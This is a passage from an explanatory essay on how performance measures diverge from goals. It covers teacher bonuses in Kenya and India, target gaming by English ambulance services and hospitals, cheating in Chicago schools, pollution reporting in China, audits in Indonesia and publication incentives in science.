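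After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, two subjects that did not count towards the bonus. If the bonus had drawn effort away from those subjects, and nothing had made up for it, the scores should have fallen. Pupils also improved on questions that tested familiar material in an unfamiliar way.

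Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that, once they accounted for pupils' progress in maths and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to gains in science and social studies. So the teachers probably did nothing special for the unrewarded subjects. Their pupils had become better at reading and arithmetic, which helped them learn the other subjects. In Baker's terms, effort on the rewarded subjects added more to the goal than the test scores in those subjects showed.

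### Why the two trials differed

Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reason to expect a good result from bonuses in India, where a national study had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. When people do little work for a fixed salary, a bonus can add a lot of effort while diverting little from other tasks. But Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often, so this alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries' results.

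The size of the rewards doesn't explain much either. About half the Kenyan schools won, and a winning teacher received goods worth roughly 2% to 4% of a year's salary. The Indian bonuses averaged about 3%.

Kenya's prizes all went to whole schools, which gives each teacher some reason to leave the work to colleagues. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, against 0.15 for group bonuses. The use of group prizes may therefore partly explain why Kenya's results differed from India's. But the Indian results for science and social studies combine schools with individual bonuses and schools with group bonuses, so they cannot show whether group bonuses alone helped these unrewarded subjects.

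Differences between the tests seem a more promising explanation. The Kenyan exams were almost entirely multiple choice, and a teacher could raise the school's average by getting one more pupil to turn up and guess. The Indian tests had more open questions, some of which a testing firm had written to check understanding, and the number of pupils who missed the tests did not differ between bonus schools and the others. Indian teachers had fewer easy ways to raise scores, so they had more reason to teach. In other words, the angle between f and g was probably smaller in India. Neither trial varied the type of test, though, so this explanation is a guess.

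Glewwe and colleagues raise the less flattering possibility that Indian pupils had learned exam technique and used it in the other subjects too. The Indian data offer some evidence against this. In five of six comparisons in maths and language, bonus schools gained about as much on open questions as on multiple-choice ones.

Results elsewhere are also mixed. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which bonuses had no effect on learning. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate that scores in Kentucky rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test.

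### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The agents described so far know that the measure and the goal are different. A teacher who drills pupils for a bonus, for instance, may privately regret it. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for cases where people lose sight of the difference and treat the measure as the goal. For example, a shop manager responsible for customer loyalty may earn a bonus based on a satisfaction survey. Over time, the manager may come to think of loyalty as the survey score and see no reason to do anything that doesn't raise the score.

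*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in two experiments that managers tend to use measures as surrogates for the strategy behind them, but do so less when their pay depends on several measures of the same strategic aim. Having several measures perhaps makes it easier to remember that none of them is the aim itself.

Surrogation resembles the behavior of Merton's officials, who came to value a rule for its own sake. It also makes effort diversion harder to reverse. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, teachers return to their old balance of effort when a school drops the bonus, because they still know what they were neglecting. But a manager who has forgotten what the survey was for may keep chasing the score even after the bonus is gone.

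### Weaker incentives and separate jobs

The simplest remedy is to pay less for the measured task. People then put less effort into it, and the loss is greatest where they would do little without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this remedy explains why incentives inside firms tend to be weak. When they wrote, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit reward for sales or profit, while people who ran identical restaurants as franchises kept at least 90% of their sales. Franchisees who neglect a restaurant also lose part of its value as a business. This gives them a strong reward for upkeep, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to draw their effort away from it.

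The theory also predicts weaker incentives where measures are noisier, but this prediction has less empirical support. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions whether firms in more uncertain settings use less performance pay.

An employer can also protect unmeasured work by restricting activities that compete with it. Commissions keep a salesperson focused on selling, so the employer can be relaxed about personal business during office hours. An official on a fixed salary has no comparable incentive, so the model predicts stricter rules for officials. Some rules that look like pointless bureaucracy may serve this purpose.

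When tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to another, even if the two are equally good at all of them. One teacher could then earn a large bonus for teaching basic skills, while another taught higher-order thinking on a fixed salary and had no measured task to draw effort away. Some tasks cannot be separated. For example, a homeowner needs the same builder to be both punctual and careful.

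### Keeping the weights secret

Students who don't know which topics an exam will cover are safest studying the whole syllabus. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended this uncertainty for civil service exams. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it makes sense to build similar uncertainty into pay schemes.

In their model, the agent finds one of two tasks easier, and the principal does not know which. If the principal publishes the pay rates, the agent concentrates on the easier task. Suppose instead that a school promises £2 a point for one subject and £1 a point for another, but does not reveal which is which until after the exams. A teacher who gains 100 points in one subject receives either £200 or £100, while a teacher who gains 50 in each receives £150 either way. Teachers who dislike risk will therefore tend to balance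 their effort, even if they find one subject easier.

The school has to pay for this, because teachers will want compensation for the extra uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better if the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to balance the two tasks, or if a balance between them isn't valuable enough. The remedy also requires a measure of both tasks, so it can't help a school that has no way of scoring higher-order thinking.

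### Judgement and motivation

A head teacher who sits in on lessons can reward curiosity and clear explanation without a formula. But the head may have favourites, and teachers may put their effort into impressing the head. *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice* (2024), a commentary on proxy failure, argues more generally that organisations turned to metrics because people distrust subjective impressions as unjust, but that metrics are corrupted in a different way. Replacing a test with the head's opinion exchanges one set of errors for another, and which is worse depends on the school.

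Employers can also choose people who care about the work that nobody can measure. Most research on motivation recommends hiring people who share the employer's aims, but in *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that an employer should sometimes hire a manager who cares more than the employer does about the poorly measured goal.

In one model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and environmental performance, and knows more than the board about what the money will achieve. A large bonus for profit encourages the manager to use that knowledge, but tilts spending too far towards profit. A bonus for environmental performance would encourage spending that improves the environmental figures and little else. A manager who personally cares about the environment offsets the tilt towards profit, so the board can keep the large profit bonus. Holmstrom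 and Milgrom would have weakened the bonus or split the job, but a single budget decision cannot be split. The advantage of having a committed manager disappears if the manager knows no more than the board, or if the measures are perfect or useless.

This could explain why some companies profess environmental goals but pay their executives almost entirely for financial results. Critics call such companies insincere, and pay figures alone cannot settle the matter because both explanations predict the same pay. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model also predicts that companies that measure environmental performance poorly will hire the most environmentally committed managers, and that these managers may earn the most. Testing that prediction would help to tell the two explanations apart. If commitment does pay that well, candidates who lack it have a strong incentive to claim it, which the basic model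 leaves out.

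## Manipulating the measure: targets in public services

A teacher who drills pupils for a bonus may neglect other work, but the pupils still earn their marks. Other agents change the record. Suppose a government wants ambulances to reach dying patients sooner, and tells each ambulance service to arrive within eight minutes. A service can put on more crews at busy times so that they arrive sooner. It can *reclassify* calls, for example by deciding that a patient it will reach late was never an emergency. Or it can *falsify* its records and enter 7:55 when the crew took 8:20. All three bring the service closer to its target, but only the extra crews help patients. Reclassification and falsification are both gaming, though when the definition of an emergency is vague, a service can reclassify calls without recording anything false.

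The published figures look the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence. They can check whether results bunch just inside the threshold, or compare the rewarded measure with one that nobody gains by raising. When a government changes the measuring instrument, they can also check whether the figures jump.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

In 1996 the British government set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. English services had until March 2001 to meet it, but only three did so in the year ending that month.

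The government first published star ratings for hospitals in 2001. The ratings gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation between zero and three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Twelve hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The government extended the ratings to ambulance services in 2002. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 services met the eight-minute target.

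*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of the services. Where staff record times honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no abrupt change at eight minutes. In some services, the inspectors found a spike at eight minutes and fewer calls than expected just after it.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how the inspectors tested whether chance could explain such a break. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00 and used it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most services with a marked break, the recorded number fell outside the prediction's 95% margin of error. But a spike alone doesn't prove cheating. One service had a spike at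 every whole minute because its staff often rounded the times they entered.

Falsified times explain only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic "corrections" raised a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Some services had changed how they worked. Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and improved its staffing.

But that estimate covers only the times that staff altered, and reclassification may have mattered more. The government let each service decide what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it in time. This would reduce the number of late category A calls without creating a sharp break at eight minutes, so the inspectors' test could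 easily miss it. The inspectors found hard evidence of reclassification in just one case.

The star ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and services reached hardly any more of them within eight minutes than before. A slower standard for the same calls counted for little in the ratings, and the number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05. So some of the improvement in category A probably came from effort diversion. Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more calls in eight minutes. This would have really improved the service in towns but worsened it in the countryside.

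Still, weak incentives produced worse results. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target but did not publish rankings or shame the services that missed it. On average, both reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. The Welsh service kept failing even though it spent more per head than rural English services. The government lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too.

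It is unclear how many lives the English improvement saved. The government had claimed that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year. Bevan and Hamblin cite Scottish data in which 6% of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived, and an estimate that 8% would have survived if ambulances had reached them within eight minutes, or 10% within five. Speed clearly matters, but eight minutes is not a threshold for survival. Ambulance staff complained that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also counting the patients whose hearts start beating again, because falsifying response times would not improve that figure.

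The target later encouraged a different kind of waste. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, ambulance services sent several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time, and stood down one vehicle in four before it got there.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and school administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test of reading and maths between 1993 and 2000. They did not have the answer sheets, so they could not check them for erased answers.

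They looked for two signs together. One was a large gain in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, because altering answers on one test does not raise pupils' scores on the next. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as an identical block of answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Strange answer patterns and unusual swings in scores can each appear by chance. In most classrooms the two had little to do with each other, but unusual swings rose sharply in the classrooms with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating, and estimated that it happened in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they altered data to imitate a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, their method detected the cheating less than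 60% of the time. A good teacher who produced the same gain honestly would be wrongly flagged only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school system let them test the method. They chose classrooms for a closely supervised retest a few weeks after the official one, and NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) gives the total as 117. This table shows how far the classes had improved since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale:

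| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. The classes in the first and third rows had unusually high gains, so some regression to the mean was likely in both. But the classes with normal answers kept almost all their gains, while those with suspicious answers lost more than half of theirs in reading. Jacob and Levitt suspect that the second row contains weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned.

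The cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed the test. In low-achieving classrooms, each policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. The rate did not change significantly in high-achieving classrooms, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy. The city never closed and restaffed an elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

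Schools can also keep some pupils' scores from counting. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools under pressure placed more pupils in special education, where scores often did not count, and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official tests.

### When the instrument changes

China's central government relied on local officials to report air pollution, and suspected some of them of tampering with the readings. In 2014 it began switching to automatic monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and just after each switch. Starting a new monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings must come from how people had been measuring or reporting pollution. Places switched on different days, so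 a spell of bad weather or a national holiday can't explain the result either.

Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. If the new readings were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

However, a new machine may read higher than an old one even if nobody tampered with either. The working paper *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, offers some evidence against this explanation, because the jump in readings was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Officials in heavily polluted cities had the most to hide. It is harder to see why a difference between machines would depend on a city's income, although the pattern doesn't rule out that explanation.

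The false readings also misled residents. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they would have protected themselves better if they had known how bad the air was.

European carmakers found legal ways to improve their official emissions figures. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and for years it measured them in a laboratory test with generous tolerances. A maker could choose favourable tyres and temperatures that few drivers would match. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official fuel consumption with drivers' own records and estimated that cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017.

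The gap grew as the limits tightened, which suggests that makers were increasingly designing and preparing cars for the test. A constant gap would show only that the test was unrealistic. The European Union began to replace the test in 2017 and later required new cars to carry meters that record actual fuel use. The European Commission's 2024 report on these meters found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because people charged them less and drove them on petrol more than the test assumes. The gap for hybrids is largely a fault in the measure itself, but makers still benefit from it when they sell hybrids that run mostly on petrol.

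### The four-hour target in emergency departments

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government later reduced to 95%. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs, and that hospitals could face a financial penalty.

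Hospitals often gamed the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood report that some left patients in ambulances outside the building until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients said so in a survey. The gap is large, though false reporting may not explain all of it, because patients may misremember or count their wait from an earlier point than the hospital does.

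Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target probably saved lives, though a sceptic might have expected it to do patients little good.

They also used bunching, but to estimate how the target affected patients. Under the target, many patients left the department just before four hours, and few left just after. The researchers used the distribution of waits away from the threshold to estimate how long patients would have waited without a target. They compared this estimate with the actual waits to work out which waits the target had changed, and by how much. They then compared the treatment and deaths of the affected patients with what they would have expected without the target.

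The target cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital. Admission ends the wait counted towards the target, so doctors may have admitted some patients to meet it. But mortality among the affected patients was 14% lower.

The mortality result is the most convincing of these because the target did not reward hospitals for reducing deaths. If the bunching came entirely from clerks falsifying departure times, we would expect no effect on deaths. However, the result depends on a correct estimate of what would have happened without the target, because every hospital in England had to meet it and there was no comparison group.

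Extra admissions could also have saved lives. To separate their effect from that of shorter waits, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients by the severity of their condition and by how crowded the hospital was. Mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and larger increases in admissions were not associated with larger falls in mortality. In a column for VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison is not causal but think it strongly suggests that shorter waits were responsible.

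Later evidence from England fits this explanation. A study of more than five million patients treated between 2016 and 2018 found that those who waited over five hours for a hospital bed were more likely to die within 30 days. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours. The study is observational, and crowded hospitals may be worse in other ways. Australia introduced its own four-hour rule from 2009. Open Forum reports that the rule reduced crowding but that a study of 16 hospitals left its effect on deaths unclear.

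English hospitals have not met the target for years. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the NHS as a whole had missed it since 2015, as demand grew and hospitals filled up. In 2022 NHS England was planning to abolish the target. Black (2022) argued against this in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, because of the deaths linked to long waits. The target survived, but NHS England's planning guidance for 2025–26 asked hospitals to deal with at least 78% of patients within four hours by March 2026, below the formal standard of 95%.

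### Hospital waiting lists in England and Scotland

The English government also limited how long patients could wait for planned operations. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* lists the maximum wait as 18 months in 2000, 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Managers who missed these targets faced the same star ratings and threat to their jobs. Critics called this regime "targets and terror".

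Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt this regime, so it offers a comparison. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) measured how the share of patients waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months changed in England after 2001, and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland.

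The effect went in the same direction in the published and unpublished data, but its size differed. One reason may be that Scotland's published statistics, as Bevan and Hamblin note, left out large numbers of patients who were waiting for treatment. Figures can be misleading even in a country without harsh targets.

According to Bevan and Hood, by the end of March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland and 16% in Wales. England was also spending much more on health in these years, which could explain part of any improvement. Bevan and Hamblin cite research that rules out total funding as the reason for differences between the UK's health services, but the way the English service spent its new money is harder to rule out.

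Some of the English figures were false. Auditors reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 auditors checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three. These cases are serious, but too few to account for a nationwide change.

The more worrying possibility is that hospitals cut waits by neglecting other patients. In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for signs of this using both the comparison with Scotland and data on individual English hospitals. They found that waits fell without any apparent decline in other aspects of care.

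That is an average, and it can hide severe harm in one place. A parliamentary committee reported that one major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms show that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort, because new and existing patients compete for the same appointments. Propper and colleagues' results suggest that such diversion was not typical of the care they could measure.

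### Why some targets did more good than others

All the English targets carried severe consequences, so the strength of the incentive can't explain why some did more good than others. It may explain why they had any effect. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a quality ranking of 24 hospitals. These hospitals then made significantly more effort to improve than hospitals that received a private report or no report. The ranking did not cause them to gain or lose patients, so their managers seem to have acted to protect the hospital's reputation. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that people would probably not take a measure seriously enough to improve anything if they had no incentive to game it.

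How much good a target does depends on how close the measure is to the goal. Almost every patient benefits from a shorter stay in an emergency department, and shorter stays seem to prevent deaths, so even a manager who cares only about keeping their job does some good by shortening them. Higher marks on a reading test are worth much less to a child who can't read any better.

Even a measure very close to the goal can fail if those being measured can choose whom it covers. New York State has published death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and surgeon, since 1989. By 1992 it had the lowest death rate of any US state, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But researchers found that such reports give surgeons an incentive to turn away the most difficult patients, some of whom stand to gain most from an operation.

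Who records the result also matters. Control-room staff timed their own ambulances, school staff collected their own pupils' answer sheets, and Chinese officials reported their own cities' pollution. In Chicago, suspected cheating was about 50% more likely in classrooms where teachers tested their own class than in those where teachers swapped classes. The jump in Chinese pollution readings is stronger evidence, because the recorder changed on a known day and little else changed at the same time.

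Falsification is less common when it takes more work, and evidence from Chicago schools suggests that even a small obstacle can reduce it. In classrooms with pupils from more than one grade, where a cheating teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers, suspected cheating was 65% less common. These classrooms may have differed from others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, so the extra work may not explain the whole difference.

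### Audits

People who can easily falsify a record may still report honestly if someone is likely to check it. Nobody systematically checked the English health figures. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suggest a cynical explanation: ministers wanted to announce shorter waits, so they gained nothing by asking whether the figures were true.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits in a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages received money to build a road and reported what they had spent. Independent engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between the reported cost and the estimate as missing spending. Such estimates contain errors, but because he assigned the audits at random, the errors should be about the same with and without an audit.

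Normally, a project had a 4% chance of a government audit. In about half of the villages, Olken raised this to 100% and told the people running the projects in advance. Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. These villages put more materials into their roads, so the audits changed the roads themselves and not just the accounts. The audits had this effect even though many people considered the auditing agency corrupt.

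Olken also tried to increase monitoring by villagers by inviting more of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. A villager who has lost wages has a personal reason to complain, while everyone shares the loss from a thinner layer of gravel. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept the forms away from local officials.

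Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and reached a more favourable view of the villagers. Wider participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit. The effect disappeared in audited villages, perhaps because people left the monitoring to the auditors. If the reanalysis is right, a government that cannot afford to audit every project might get good results by relying on residents to monitor the rest.

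An audit also has to lead to corrective action. Inspectors identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altered response times. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, its control-room staff were still altering them, changing the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Bevan and Hood recommend independent checks on the data and unannounced visits, because staff can prepare for an inspection they know about. They also suggest making monitoring less predictable, as with speed cameras that drivers can see without knowing whether they are on. This resembles the secret weights that Ederer and colleagues studied, but it doesn't require the government to hide what it wants. Hospitals would know that waiting times mattered, but not which week's records an auditor would ask to see.

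## Rewarding publications and citations in science

Universities and funders want reliable and useful knowledge, but they reward what they can count, such as papers, citations and the prestige of journals, because scientific findings are hard to check. Checking a finding usually means repeating the study, and Smaldino and McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) estimates that researchers have repeated fewer than 1% of psychology studies. Even an honest researcher can therefore publish a great deal that is neither reliable nor useful.

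### How poor methods can spread without cheating

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories never cheat and never change their methods in order to publish more. But other labs copy the methods of those that publish most, as happens when a productive professor's students set up their own labs and work the way they learned. The model therefore leaves out the behavior in a common complaint about science, that researchers cut corners because publishing is rewarded.

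The model has 100 labs. Each has a *power*, W, which is the chance that its methods detect an effect that really exists. Each also has a level of *effort*, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour. Effort slows a lab down, so that in each round it starts a project with probability 1 − 0.2 × log10(e). But effort also lowers the false positive rate, α, which is the chance that the lab reports an effect when there is none:

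α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

A lab could detect every real effect by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would be wrong about all the false ones. Avoiding false positives while keeping statistical power high takes work, such as collecting a larger sample.

Only one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish a new result only if it is positive. For a lab with a power of 0.8, the formulas imply these averages over 100 rounds:

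| Effort | Projects | False positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses, but its readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

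After each round, the oldest lab in a random sample of ten closes. The lab that has earned the most credit from its publications in a second sample of ten then produces a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath started every lab at an effort of 75, held power at 0.8 and ran the model for a million rounds. Effort collapsed, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of published positive findings that are false, rose steeply.

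### Why replication did not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath simulated whether replication could deter careless research. A lab earned one point for a new finding and lost 100 if another lab failed to replicate it. Even when up to half of all projects had to be replications, labs' effort still fell to near its minimum, though more slowly.

To see why in a simplified case, take the first two labs in the table and suppose that each false finding has a 5% chance of being refuted. The careful lab, with 8 papers and 3 false findings, does better on average, with an expected score of about −7 compared with about −50 for the careless lab, which has 20 papers and 14 false findings. But about half of all careless labs will have no findings refuted and will score 20, which no careful lab can match. If five of the ten labs in a draw are careless, the chance that at least one of them scores 20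 is about 96%, and the model copies the top scorer. A university that hires only the most productive candidates does something similar.

Smaldino and McElreath also let the labs' replication rate evolve and reported that it rose slowly to about 8% of projects, but this result came from a coding error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the other results. In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100% of projects after about 730,000 rounds, then declines.

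This makes sense given the rewards. A replication earned half a point, and journals accepted it whatever the result, while a careful lab's test of a new hypothesis came out positive only one time in eight. But the reward gave labs no reason to do replications well, and they gained by doing them quickly, so effort fell. Once labs had become careless enough for most tests of new hypotheses to come out positive, new findings earned more than replications again.

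### Which assumptions matter

In the model, careless labs get much of their advantage from journals' refusal to publish negative results. If journals gave every result equal credit, the least careful lab would publish only 1.6 times as much as the most careful one, because it works faster. Some journals have begun to make this change by accepting studies before the results are known. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a follow-up by Smaldino and two colleagues, finds that publishing negative results can reduce the share of false findings in the literature but is less likely to improve labs' methods.

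The scarcity of true hypotheses also matters. If half of all new hypotheses were true, the least careful lab would publish 2.8 times as much as the most careful one. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) builds on this by letting labs spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses more likely to be true. Rigorous methods can then survive even without replication. So rewarding publications does not inevitably cause the decline, and fields with strong theory should suffer less from it.

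The model also assumes that only publications affect a lab's success. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers also depend on the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues, and that these may be enough to keep standards up in some fields. A similar model in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) includes people's wish to do their job well. In that model, practices get worse only up to a point, which depends on how strong that wish is and how much the proxy reveals about the goal.

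Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence that something like this has happened by collecting 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering work from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. Small studies are cheap, and journals publish them. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a related model by Higginson and Munafò, in which researchers do best for their careers by running many small studies with a power of only 10% to 40%.

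Selection would explain why the warnings had so little effect. But the reviews show that methods stayed poor, not that they got worse, and tight budgets or poor statistical training could also have kept studies small. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

### Cash for papers in China

Nobody in the model responds to incentives, but Chinese universities gave researchers a financial incentive to publish. Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying its staff $25 for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science, a commercial index. The university then published more such papers than any other in China for seven years running, and other universities copied its policy.

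*Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 of these policies from 100 universities. Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, about twenty times a professor's average annual salary. By 2016, an article in *Nature* or *Science* earned an average of $43,783, while one in *PLOS One*, a large journal that does not select for importance, earned $984. Most policies paid only the first author, which gave other contributors little reason to help. Retraction Watch's *Paid to publish* (2017) found cash prizes for papers in other countries too.

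One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of all the cash the university paid out for papers between 2004 and 2009. He concentrated on finding and reporting new crystal structures. This is a pure case of effort diversion, because every structure could be real and correctly described, yet the university's payments had made it unprofitable for him to spend those years on one hard problem.

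The bonuses' effect on China's output is less clear. The country's papers in the index grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its spending on research and development grew about 33-fold. Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid more also published more.

Many universities noticed that they were paying for quantity, and by 2015 most policies set the payment by the journal's rank. Zhejiang University paid $525 for a paper in a low-ranked library science journal in 2002 and nothing by 2010, while its payment for one in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000 to $45,000 by 2015. But a journal's rank is also a proxy. It depends on the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive, which is a poor guide to any single paper in it.

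### Submissions and acceptances at *Science*

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared different kinds of reward using the records of the journal *Science*, which received 110,870 research papers between 2000 and 2009 and accepted 7.3% of them. Eleven of the 30 countries studied introduced new publication incentives in those years. The researchers estimated how each country's submissions and accepted papers changed afterwards, controlling for its research spending and for trends common to all the countries.

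| Reward | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% |
| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

Only the last figure for accepted papers is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) concluded that, at least for *Science*, long-term career rewards seem to work better than quick payments. This is plausible, since an author loses little by submitting a weak paper and might win a large bonus, whereas a career depends on many papers over many years.

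But the evidence for the comparison is thin. Only two countries changed their career rules, and only three introduced cash rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of cash on accepted papers runs from a 46% fall to a 78% rise, so cash may have worked as well as career incentives or done considerable harm. Acceptance rates did fall in countries that paid cash, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Franzoni and colleagues controlled for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. They also say they cannot test for causality. The reliable finding is that all three kinds of reward came with more submissions, and cash came with the largest increase.

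### Australia's publication formula

Australia rewarded universities instead of individuals. From 1995, it distributed part of their research funding by a formula that counted publications regardless of quality. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculates that an article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, whether it appeared in *Nature* or an obscure journal.

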